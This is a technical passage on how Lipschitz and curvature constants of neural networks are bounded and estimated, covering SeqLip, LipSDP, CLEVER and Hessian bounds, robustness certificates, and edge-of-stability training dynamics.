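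The product of the layer norms can be much larger than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, the network $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ computes $|x|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Its first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)$ and its second adds the two units. Each layer has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. Feeding the output through a second copy of the network still gives $|x|$ but doubles the product. With ten copies, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

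Trained networks show the same pattern. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, small enough for a grid search to closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product is 36 million, so a margin of 10 between the two highest scores would certify a radius of only 0.0000002.

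Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip improves on the product bound by splitting every weight matrix into two factors, finding the worst slopes for each activation layer separately, and multiplying the results. In an idealised case, where each matrix stretches mainly one direction and these directions are random, SeqLip lowers the bound by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer. For the ten-layer network this would be a factor of nearly 30,000, but the measured gain was 7.8. Finding the worst slopes takes $2^n$ trials for a layer of $n$ units, so they use a greedy search for wide layers. This search can miss the maximum, so its results, such as the figure of 5.45 million for AlexNet, are estimates and not proven bounds.

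Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse another bound, due to Combettes and Pesquet. It writes each $D_i$ as $\tfrac12(I+Z_i)$, where the entries of $Z_i$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and expands the product. With one hidden layer the result is

$$\tfrac12\|W_1W_0\|+\tfrac12\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|.$$

For the absolute value network, $W_1W_0=0$ and the bound is exactly 1. The bound never exceeds the product of norms. The expansion has $2^\ell$ terms for $\ell$ hidden layers, but one can group them by the last $Z_i$ they contain and compute the sum recursively. Ten hidden layers then require 66 matrix norms instead of 1,024 separate terms.

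Pintore and Després also derive bounds directly for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Direct bounds are useful for $\ell_\infty$ budgets because converting a Euclidean bound on the margin to $\ell_\infty$ divides it by $\sqrt d$, or about 55 for a CIFAR10 image. To get their simplest bound, they replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the matrices and take the norm of the result. In both norms, this bound is never larger than the product of the matrices' norms.

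### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. For a network that sums $n$ units, $\sum_k\max(0,\langle w_k,x\rangle)$, the gradient at $x$ is the sum of the vectors $w_k$ whose units are active. If these vectors are linearly independent, every combination of active units occurs at some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector that is a sum of some of the $w_k$.

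Let $\sigma_k$ be 1 for the vectors in the sum and 0 for the others, and let $W$ be the matrix with rows $w_k$. The squared length of the sum is $\sigma^\top WW^\top\sigma$, a convex quadratic function of $\sigma$. With 100 units, $\sigma$ can take about $10^{30}$ values. Maximising such functions over the corners of a cube is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

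The theorem concerns the hardest networks and does not rule out good upper bounds. The survey by Luo and colleagues describes LipMIP, a method that uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on a bounded set of inputs, but requires a lot of computation.

### LipSDP

A tighter bound in polynomial time comes from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, LipSDP, replaces each activation function with an inequality. Suppose that the values entering one unit for two different inputs differ by $\Delta z$, and that the unit's outputs differ by $\Delta a$. If the slope of the activation lies between 0 and 1, then

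$$\Delta a^2\le\Delta a\,\Delta z.$$

LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative weight and adds the results. It searches for weights with which the sum implies that the squared change in the output is at most $\rho$ times the squared change in the input. The sum implies this whenever a certain matrix, which depends linearly on $\rho$ and the weights, has no positive eigenvalues. Minimising $\rho$ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to its global minimum. The Lipschitz constant is then at most $\sqrt\rho$.

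For the absolute value network one can do this by hand. Let the input change by $\Delta$ and the two units' outputs by $a$ and $b$. The inequalities are $a^2\le a\Delta$ and $b^2\le-b\Delta$. Adding them with equal weights gives $a^2+b^2\le(a-b)\Delta$, and therefore

$$(a+b)^2 = 2(a^2+b^2)-(a-b)^2 \le 2(a-b)\Delta-(a-b)^2 = \Delta^2-(\Delta-a+b)^2 \le \Delta^2.$$

The output changes by $a+b$, so LipSDP proves the exact constant of 1. The product of norms uses only the fact that an activation never enlarges a change, while LipSDP also uses the fact that a unit's output never moves in the opposite direction to its input. If slopes could range from $-1$ to 1, the value 2 would be attainable. In deeper networks, LipSDP tightens the bound further by following the same changes through all layers, whereas the product of norms assumes that each layer receives the direction it stretches most.

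On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and the method of Combettes and Pesquet. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants, because the bounds are close to $\|W_\ell\cdots W_0\|$, which they use as a lower bound. However, this quantity can exceed the true constant, so the agreement is encouraging but does not prove that the bounds are nearly exact. For example, the network $\max(0,-\max(0,x))$ is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product of its weights has norm 1.

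One version of LipSDP is wrong because it adds inequalities for pairs of units that can fail. It assumes that $\Delta a_1-\Delta a_2$ and $\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2$ satisfy the same inequality as $\Delta a$ and $\Delta z$ for a single unit. Suppose one ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1 while another's goes from $-1$ to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, but only the first output changes, so the assumed inequality becomes $1\le0$. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by allowing only one weight per unit, as in the calculation above.

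The main limitation is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every input coordinate and every hidden unit. For one hidden layer, the version with one weight per unit took 5 seconds with 500 units and 735 seconds with 3,000. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a $32\times32$ image has 65,536 units, and storing a dense matrix of that size takes 34 gigabytes. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network with 50,000 units in 12 minutes by splitting it into pieces of five layers and multiplying the pieces' constants, but this brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

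Any weights satisfying the matrix condition give a valid bound, even if they are not optimal, and newer methods exploit this. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews several of them. ECLipsE constructs suitable weights directly instead of solving the full program, and in experiments its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. EP-LipSDP rewrites the program as an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound.

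### Estimating the constant from samples

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates a Lipschitz constant near one input. It draws random points around the input in batches and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and takes the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate. Luo and colleagues note that CLEVER scales to large networks and often gives tight estimates, but does not provide a formal certificate.

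Plain sampling can far underestimate the true constant, even in two dimensions. For the ten-layer network in the table above, the steepest gradient at any data point was 10.0, while the grid search found 17.1. CLEVER's extrapolation is meant to correct such underestimates, but it can't account for steeper gradients if the samples show no sign of them.

A common objection to CLEVER is that it overestimates robustness under gradient masking, where a network's gradients are uninformative although small changes to the input still alter its output. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is flat except for a rise of 1 over a stretch of length one millionth. Its Lipschitz constant is a million, but 1,000 random points all miss the rise with a probability of 99.9%. Every batch maximum is then zero, and so is the estimate. Rounding a network's inputs has a similar effect, because it makes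 the gradient zero almost everywhere. Dividing the margin by an estimate of zero suggests unlimited robustness. An upper bound computed from the weights would account for the steep rise, however rarely random points land on it.

### The Hessian as a sum over layers

Curvature bounds need one more derivative. Let $m(x)$ be the margin between two classes in a network with a twice differentiable activation $\sigma$. Let $z_i$ be the values entering the activations of layer $i$, $B_i$ their Jacobian with respect to $x$, and $q_i$ the gradient of $m$ with respect to the outputs of that layer. Singla and Feizi derive the formula

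$$\nabla^2m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}B_i^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(q_i\odot\sigma''(z_i)\big)\,B_i,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices themselves are linear and add no curvature, so every term comes from the bend of an activation. A unit contributes a lot if its activation bends sharply at the current value, if the input moves that value quickly, and if the margin depends strongly on the unit's output.

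To get a bound that holds for every input, Singla and Feizi replace each factor by its largest possible size. The second derivative is at most about 0.096 for sigmoid and 0.77 for tanh. They bound $B_i$ by a product of layer norms, and since $B_i$ appears twice, any looseness in that product is squared. With one hidden layer, only $\sigma''(z_1)$ depends on the input, so they can bound each diagonal entry separately. This gives tighter limits and separates upward from downward curvature.

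### Composing curvature bounds

Entesari and colleagues work with one block of layers at a time and avoid second derivatives. Suppose a block $a$ feeds into a block $b$. Let $L_a$ and $L_b$ be their Lipschitz constants, and $K_a$ and $K_b$ the Lipschitz constants of their Jacobians $Da$ and $Db$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole at $x$ is $Db(a(x))\,Da(x)$. Between inputs $x$ and $y$ it changes by at most

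$$\|Db(a(x))\|\,\|Da(x)-Da(y)\|+\|Db(a(x))-Db(a(y))\|\,\|Da(y)\|.$$

The first term is at most $L_bK_a\|x-y\|$. In the second, $a(x)$ and $a(y)$ are at most $L_a\|x-y\|$ apart and $Da(y)$ has norm at most $L_a$. The curvature bound for the whole is therefore

$$K\le L_bK_a+K_bL_a^2.$$

A tanh layer whose matrix has norm 2 and rows of length at most 1 has a Lipschitz constant of about 2 and a curvature bound of about 1.5. For two layers with these constants, the composition rule gives a curvature bound of $2\times1.5+1.5\times2^2=9$. A third such layer raises the bound to $2\times9+1.5\times4^2=42$. For $k$ layers that each have Lipschitz constant $L$ and curvature bound $K$, the bound is $KL^{k-1}(L^k-1)/(L-1)$, or $kK$ if $L=1$.

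| Layers | Lipschitz bound, $L=2$ | Curvature bound, $L=2$ | Curvature bound, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 180 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 785,664 | 15 |

The curvature bound grows roughly as the square of the network's Lipschitz bound when each layer has Lipschitz constant $L=2$, but only in proportion to depth when $L=1$. This is one reason to build networks from layers with small Lipschitz constants.

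Entesari and colleagues use tighter Lipschitz bounds than the product of norms at each step, which slows the growth. Their method also covers convolutional and residual networks. It applies to ELU activations, whose slope is Lipschitz continuous when the ELU parameter has its usual value of 1, although their second derivative jumps at zero.

The same rule gives the constant $L_{xx}$ of the loss, which the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues requires. Cross-entropy, as a function of the scores, has Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt2$ and smoothness constant at most $\tfrac12$. If the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$ and curvature bound $K$, then $L_{xx}\le\sqrt2\,K+\tfrac12L^2$. For the two-layer example with $L=4$ and $K=9$, the bound is about 20.7, and any penalty above it makes the inner problem provably concave.

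### Measured curvature, with and without a penalty

Singla and Feizi measured how loose their bound is on sigmoid networks trained on MNIST with their version of adversarial training and a curvature penalty of weight 0.01. For a sampled estimate, they took the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any test image for each pair of correct class and runner-up, then averaged over the pairs. They averaged the proven bound over the same pairs.

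| Layers | Penalty | Curvature at test images | Proven bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.8 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | No | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.0 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 | No | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |

Without the penalty, the measured curvature grew 12-fold from two layers to four, while the bound grew almost 5,000-fold. For four-layer tanh networks, the bound was 37 million and the measured value was 914. The true constant could lie anywhere between the two, since the curvature may be highest far from any test image.

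The penalty reduced clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the four-layer sigmoid network, it reduced the measured curvature by a factor of 52 and the bound by a factor of about 34,000, so most of the improvement came from a tighter bound rather than a flatter network. For a margin of 1 and a slope of 0.5 at the input, the curvature certificate gives a radius of 0.0024 without the penalty, where the bound is 343,582, and 0.40 with it, where the bound is 10.2. If the true constant without the penalty were 87, the radius would be 0.15, about 60 times the radius certified with the bound.

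### Anchored and local constants

The anchored constant at $x$, which Entesari and colleagues use in their certificates, is the largest value of $\|a(x)-a(y)\|/\|x-y\|$ over all $y \neq x$. It is at least the slope at $x$ and at most the global constant. For tanh at 2, the slope is 0.07 and the anchored constant is 0.58, which is the slope of the line that passes through the curve at 2 and is tangent to it near $-0.77$. Entesari and colleagues compute such tangent points numerically in advance for a grid of values and look them up when needed. For ReLU, the anchored constant over the whole line is 1 at every $x$, so it is no tighter than the global constant.

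The composition rule has an anchored version:

$$K(x)\le L_b\,K_a(x)+\|Da(x)\|\,K_b(a(x))\,L_a(x).$$

Here $K(x)$, $K_a(x)$, $K_b(a(x))$ and $L_a(x)$ are anchored constants, and $\|Da(x)\|$ is the norm of the Jacobian of $a$ at $x$. Only $L_b$ remains global, because the proof uses the slope of $b$ at the perturbed input, which is unknown. In the two-layer example, if $\|Da(x)\|=0.5$, $L_a(x)=1$ and the other constants stay the same, the curvature bound falls from 9 to $2\times1.5+0.5\times1.5\times1=3.75$. With the same margin of 1 and slope of 0.5, the certified radius rises from 0.42 to 0.61. On MNIST, Entesari and colleagues found that anchoring significantly tightened both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds of fully connected networks of various depths.

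A local bound instead restricts both points to a region around the input, so it can certify a radius only as far as that region extends, unlike an anchored bound, which holds at any distance. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes local Lipschitz bounds by giving every unit its own range of possible slopes within the region. In a small enough region, most ReLU units are always on or always off, so their slopes are known exactly. The method's proven upper bounds approach the norm of the exact Jacobian as the region shrinks.

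Local bounds have helped less with curvature. For networks with more than two layers, Singla and Feizi tried bounding the activation derivatives only over a region around the input, but this hardly improved on the global curvature bound.

### Random networks and the law of robustness

Random networks give a rare case in which theory determines the true constant almost exactly. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with Gaussian weights of the size that practitioners use to start training. For networks with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ hidden layers, one output and no biases, they prove that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, of order

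$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(e\ell)}.$$

The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8, but it multiplies the product of norms by about 11,600, because each of the nine extra matrices has norm close to $2\sqrt2$. At initialisation, the product's growth with depth is thus almost entirely an artefact of the method.

The theorem requires very wide layers, with about ten billion units each for CIFAR10 inputs and ten hidden layers, not counting an unspecified constant. When the biases are drawn at random from a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian, the proven upper bound is weaker and grows with the square root of the depth and slightly with the width. Neither result covers trained networks.

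After training, the data limit how small the constants can be. If a network outputs $1$ and $-1$ at two inputs a distance $s$ apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least $2/s$. If it outputs $1$, $-1$ and $1$ at three successive points spaced $s$ apart on a line, its curvature bound is at least $4/s^2$.

The law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in a general form, relates a model's Lipschitz constant to its number of parameters. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise would allow on new data, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to logarithmic factors. Keeping the constant bounded therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, which is 154 million for CIFAR10. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out roughly like a Gaussian in all $d$ dimensions. Natural images vary in far fewer directions, so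 154 million may be too high. Dirksen and colleagues add that the law covers only the Euclidean constant, leaving $\ell_\infty$ and other norms open.

*Does Order Matter* describes Wu and colleagues' extension to arbitrary distributions on a bounded set, where the lower bound is of order $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR10 this expression is 1.004, so the bound hardly restricts anything in high dimensions.

*Does Order Matter* also connects the law to robustness on unseen data. Consider squared loss, with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the clean training loss is $R$, an adversary with a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise the training loss to at most $(\sqrt R+L\varepsilon)^2$, since it changes the output by at most $L\varepsilon$. On new data the expected loss is at least $\sigma^2$, even with no adversary. The gap between adversarial test and training loss is therefore at least

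$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt R+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $R=0.01$ and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is at least 0.21. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore still overfit robustly if it memorises noisy labels, and a smaller constant increases the gap that this bound guarantees.

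## How the parameter-side and mixed constants are estimated

Convergence and stability proofs need $L_{\theta\theta}$ and the mixed constants as well as the input-side ones. The parameter-side and mixed constants depend on how the loss behaves as the weights change, and no finite bound on them holds for all weights. Even a network that only multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$ has a squared loss whose curvature grows without limit as the weights grow. Every proven bound therefore restricts the size of the weights.

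### Proven bounds for bounded weights

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, bound how fast a network's output changes with its weights. Take a network with $\ell$ hidden layers, at most $d$ units or inputs per layer and $n$ parameters, none larger than $B$ in absolute value. Let $C$ bound the slope of the activation, which must be zero at zero, and let $B$ and $C$ be at least 1. If every input coordinate lies between $-1$ and 1 and no parameter changes by more than $\delta$, then no output changes by more than

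$$(2CBd)^\ell\, n\,\delta .$$

The proof changes one parameter at a time. The values in layer $k$ can be as large as $(2CBd)^k$, so a small change to a weight there can have a large effect. Each later layer multiplies this effect by at most $CBd$. Adding the effects of all $n$ parameters gives the last factor.

A network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of width 100 and one output has 30,401 parameters, and its bound for $B=C=1$ is about $2.4\times10^{11}$. For ReLU networks of this shape, the true maximum can be calculated. The output is most sensitive when all weights, biases and inputs equal 1, because every path through the network then pushes it in the same direction. Moving all parameters together then changes the output at a rate of about $4.0\times10^8$, so the bound is about 600 times too large. Most of the bound's size, however, comes from allowing weights as large as 1. Initial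 weights in a layer of width 100 are typically about 0.14 in size, but the bound cannot be tightened to reflect this because the formula requires $B\ge1$.

Smoothness requires a bound on the gradient's rate of change, which takes one more derivative. Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, prove one for two-layer networks with smooth activations, inside a ball around the initial weights. Without biases, their network is

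$$g(\theta,x)=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^M a_m\,\sigma(\langle b_m,x\rangle),$$

where $M$ is the width. The weights of different units do not interact, so the Hessian of $g$ splits into one block per unit, and its norm is that of the largest block. If $\|x\|\le1$ and the first two derivatives of $\sigma$ are at most $C$, each block has norm at most $C(1+|a_m|)/\sqrt M$. A wide network is therefore almost linear in its weights, as long as no single weight grows large.

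The loss does not become flat in the same way. The Hessian of the squared loss $\tfrac12(g-y)^2$ is

$$\nabla_\theta g\,\nabla_\theta g^\top+(g-y)\,\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,g .$$

The second term shrinks as the width grows, but the first has norm $\|\nabla_\theta g\|^2$, an average over units that does not shrink. Nguyen and Mücke therefore require a step size below $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa^2$ bounds $\|\nabla_\theta g\|^2$ at the start of training.

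Their ball is large. For sufficiently regular targets, they prove that the weights move by at most $160\ln T$ in $T$ steps, which is about 1,100 for $T=1{,}000$. If one output weight could move that far from an initial value of 1, the block bound with $C=1$ would fall below 1 only for networks with more than 1.2 million units.

### Hessian-vector products and power iteration

For trained networks, researchers usually measure the curvature at the current weights instead. The Hessian of a network with ten million parameters has $10^{14}$ entries, too many to store, but finding its largest eigenvalue only takes products of the Hessian with vectors. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) gives the standard formula:

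$$Hv=\nabla_\theta\,\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x),\,v\rangle .$$

The software computes the gradient, takes its inner product with a fixed vector $v$, and differentiates the resulting number. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

Power iteration works here as it does for the norms of weight matrices, with $H$ in place of $W^\top W$. Each multiplication by $H$ stretches the vector $v$ most along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue, so $v$ turns towards that eigenvector and $v^\top Hv$ approaches the eigenvalue. If the next eigenvalue is 90% as large, 44 rounds reduce the relative share of its eigenvector in $v$ by a factor of 100. Stopping early still gives a lower bound on the largest absolute eigenvalue, because $|v^\top Hv|$ never exceeds it.

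Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, which may be negative. If the extreme eigenvalues are 5 and $-8$, it finds $-8$. The smoothness constant is at least 8, but the step-size limit in the descent lemma depends only on the upward curvature, which is 5. For this reason, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, uses the Lanczos algorithm, which combines successive Hessian-vector products into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate both ends of the spectrum. In its experiments, about 500 training examples were enough for a stable estimate.

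Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, applied Lanczos to open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. They replaced the second differentiation with two ordinary gradients at slightly shifted weights:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla_\theta f(\theta+hv,x)-\nabla_\theta f(\theta-hv,x)}{2h}.$$

A large step size $h$ averages the curvature over a longer segment, while a small one magnifies rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, they recommend an $h$ between 0.001 and 0.01 and expect errors of order $10^{-5}$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the best $h$ is about 0.1 and the errors are of order $10^{-2}$. They also found that ignoring the interactions between blocks of parameters, a common shortcut, can produce errors as large as the curvature itself.

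The length of this difference quotient is, apart from rounding, a lower bound on $L_{\theta\theta}$ for any $h$ and any unit vector $v$, by the definition of a Lipschitz constant. It can also detect kinks that the exact formula misses. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning*, note that PyTorch and TensorFlow assign a ReLU the slope 0 at its kink. They prove that the resulting gradient equals the ordinary one on every open set where the loss is continuously differentiable. Differentiating this gradient again therefore misses the kinks, but a finite difference can step across one. For example, the difference quotient for $|\theta|$ at $\theta=0.0005$ with $h=0.001$ is 1,000.

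### Why the measured value is too low

The constant in the theorems must hold for all parameters and all inputs, including perturbed ones. A measurement at the current weights can miss higher curvature elsewhere, so it is a local lower estimate. Liu and colleagues' Hessian measurements at attacked inputs have the same limitation.

Averaging over the data lowers the estimate further. In logistic regression at $\theta=0$ with 1,000 perpendicular inputs of length 1, the Hessian for each example has a top eigenvalue of 1/4, but the Hessian of the average loss has a top eigenvalue of 1/4,000, because each example's loss curves in a different direction. Gradient descent on the full data set depends on the smaller number, but the stability proofs for stochastic gradient descent require the larger one because each step uses a single example.

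Some papers on large models replace the eigenvalue with a proxy that takes less compute. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) computes its estimate by perturbing the weights and compares it with the true top eigenvalue for Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million parameters. The two followed each other closely throughout pretraining. Such a proxy can track changes during a run, but it doesn't provide the upper bound that a theorem needs.

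### Rescaling the layers

A ReLU satisfies $\max(0,sz)=s\max(0,z)$ for every $s>0$, so multiplying one layer's weights and biases by $s$ and dividing the next layer's weight matrix by $s$ leaves the network's output unchanged at every input. But this rescaling changes the curvature, because it divides the Hessian's diagonal block for the first of these layers by $s^2$ and multiplies the block for the next layer's weight matrix by $s^2$.

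The smallest example is the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ for a product of two weights. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), which studies the scale factors in language models, derives the Hessian for products of this kind. Here it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1\\ 2ab-1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Wherever $ab=1$, the loss is zero and its Hessian has eigenvalues $a^2+b^2$ and 0. The network computes the same function at $a=b=1$ and at $a=10$, $b=0.1$, but the top eigenvalue is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. The largest stable step size for gradient descent therefore drops from 1 to about 0.02.

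A value of $L_{\theta\theta}$ therefore means little unless one also knows how scale is distributed across the network's layers. Such networks also have no global constant, because an extreme $s$ can make any non-zero curvature in these two weight matrices arbitrarily large. Changing $s$ does not affect $L_{xx}$, because the loss remains the same function of the input. The clean loss, the adversarial loss and any certified radius that depends only on the network's function also stay the same, so a flat loss in the parameters is not by itself evidence of robustness.

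### The edge of stability

For a given starting point, the parametrisation is fixed and the top eigenvalue determines which step sizes are stable. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the step size $\eta$ also determines the eigenvalue when networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. While the top eigenvalue was below $2/\eta$, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached $2/\eta$, it stayed there or just above. The pattern held for fully connected and convolutional networks and a transformer trained on text.

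In one run, a tanh network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR10 images with a step size of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. After the eigenvalue crossed 200, the weights oscillated along the leading eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a parabola that is too steep for the step size. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but then continued to fall unevenly instead of diverging. In another run, the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 after the eigenvalue had levelled off, and the eigenvalue immediately began to rise again.

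For the same network and data, the step size can change the curvature reached in training by a factor of more than 100. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR10 with extremely small steps, the top eigenvalue rose from about 6 to 2,228. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps, and the threshold was only 12.5.

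This undermines the usual way of applying the theorems, which is to find $L_{\theta\theta}$ and then set $\eta\le1/L_{\theta\theta}$. At the edge of stability, the step size is about twice what this condition permits. Reducing the step size lets the top eigenvalue rise to a new threshold, unless the step size is already so small that the eigenvalue peaks below that threshold. Cohen and colleagues tried resetting the step size throughout training to the reciprocal of the current top eigenvalue. Training was much faster with a constant step size equal to the reciprocal of the initial eigenvalue, even though the constant step size often increased the loss.

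This pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy loss, the eigenvalue usually falls at the end of training, because the loss has little curvature once the network classifies the training data confidently. Sharpening is also weaker in wide networks, which is consistent with the almost linear behaviour of wide two-layer networks. With small random batches, the eigenvalue doesn't settle at a predictable level, though larger steps and smaller batches both lower it. Feng and Paudice's adversarially trained networks are another exception.

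### Explanations and later measurements

A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so gradient descent that becomes unstable on it stays unstable. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) credits Damian and colleagues with identifying a self-stabilising mechanism that parabolas lack. Suppose the weights alternate between $\theta+u$ and $\theta-u$, where $u$ points along the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The average of the two gradients is the gradient at $\theta$ plus about $\tfrac12\|u\|^2$ times the gradient of the top eigenvalue. The oscillation therefore pushes the weights towards lower curvature, and the push grows until the eigenvalue falls below the stability threshold and the oscillation dies out.

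In the two-weight example, one step of gradient descent multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2e^2$, where $e=ab-1$ is the current error. Moderate oscillations therefore make the two weights more equal in size, which undoes the effect of an extreme rescaling. In a run that starts at $a=10$ and $b=0.11$ with $\eta=0.025$, the top eigenvalue is initially about 100 and the threshold is 80. The error alternates in sign and grows to about 16 in magnitude before shrinking to zero, and the run ends at a minimum with a top eigenvalue of about 51.

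Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, explains the threshold with a sum over the whole run. Let $\bar f$ be the average training loss, $d_k$ the $k$-th step and $c_k$ a weighted average of the curvature along that step. With exact curvature, the descent lemma becomes an equation:

$$\bar f(\theta_{k+1})-\bar f(\theta_k)=-\frac{\|d_k\|^2}{2}\Big(\frac2\eta-c_k\Big).$$

Adding up the steps and rearranging gives

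$$\frac{\sum_k\|d_k\|^2c_k}{\sum_k\|d_k\|^2}=\frac2\eta-\frac{2\,(\text{total fall in loss})}{\sum_k\|d_k\|^2}.$$

If the loss stays bounded while the sum of the squared step lengths grows without bound, the average curvature must approach $2/\eta$. For a three-layer network on CIFAR10 with $\eta=0.5$, both $c_k$ and the top eigenvalue levelled off near 4, which equals $2/\eta$.

Litman presents this as the reason why training reaches the threshold from any starting point, but the argument depends heavily on the condition on the steps. On the parabola $\tfrac12\theta^2$ with $\eta=1$, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, and the curvature stays at 1, below the threshold $2/\eta=2$. The equation shows what value the average curvature must approach if gradient descent keeps taking sizeable steps, but it does not explain why gradient descent keeps taking them when it trains networks.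 *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that progressive sharpening occurs only when the level at which the eigenvalue would stabilise is above its initial value and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

The threshold depends on the optimiser. Cohen and colleagues show that standard momentum with parameter $\beta$ raises it to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$. At $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9$, the threshold is 380, compared with 200 without momentum. The measured eigenvalues also levelled off at the corresponding thresholds when momentum was used.

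The optimiser Muon moves each weight matrix by a step of roughly fixed spectral norm, so it needs a different measure. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes the largest curvature over directions in which no matrix has a spectral norm above 1, and divides it by $G$, the sum of the gradients' nuclear norms, to get $S$. (The nuclear norm is the dual of the spectral norm.) To second order, an exact Muon step of size $\eta$ without momentum lowers the loss by at least $\eta G(1-\eta S/2)$, so a decrease is again guaranteed only while $S<2/\eta$.

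Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability also occur in large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) found both in the OLMo-2 language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, using a measure called critical sharpness, which takes less compute.

### Estimating the mixed constants

When the loss has continuous second derivatives, $L_{\theta x}$ and $L_{x\theta}$ are equal in the Euclidean norm, so one estimate is enough for both. Estimating them requires estimating the spectral norm of the matrix $N$, which contains the derivatives of $\nabla_\theta f$ with respect to $x$.

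Double differentiation again avoids storing the matrix. For an input direction $u$ and a parameter direction $v$,

$$Nu=\nabla_\theta\,\langle\nabla_xf(\theta,x),\,u\rangle,\qquad N^\top v=\nabla_x\,\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x),\,v\rangle .$$

Power iteration with $N^\top N$, starting from a random unit vector $u$, then makes the length of $Nu$ rise towards the norm.

Random directions alone would give a poor estimate. In logistic regression with perpendicular $\theta$ and $x$, each of length 10, $N$ has a norm of about 25. With 3,072 input coordinates, $Nu$ typically has a length of about 0.7 for a random direction $u$, because $u$ is nearly perpendicular to $\theta$. One round of the procedure usually aligns $u$ almost exactly with $\theta$ and brings the estimate close to 25.

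A cruder estimate takes almost no extra computation during adversarial training. The norm of the difference between the training gradients at the clean and the attacked input, divided by the distance between the two inputs, is a lower bound on $L_{\theta x}$. This bound holds even when the activations have kinks.

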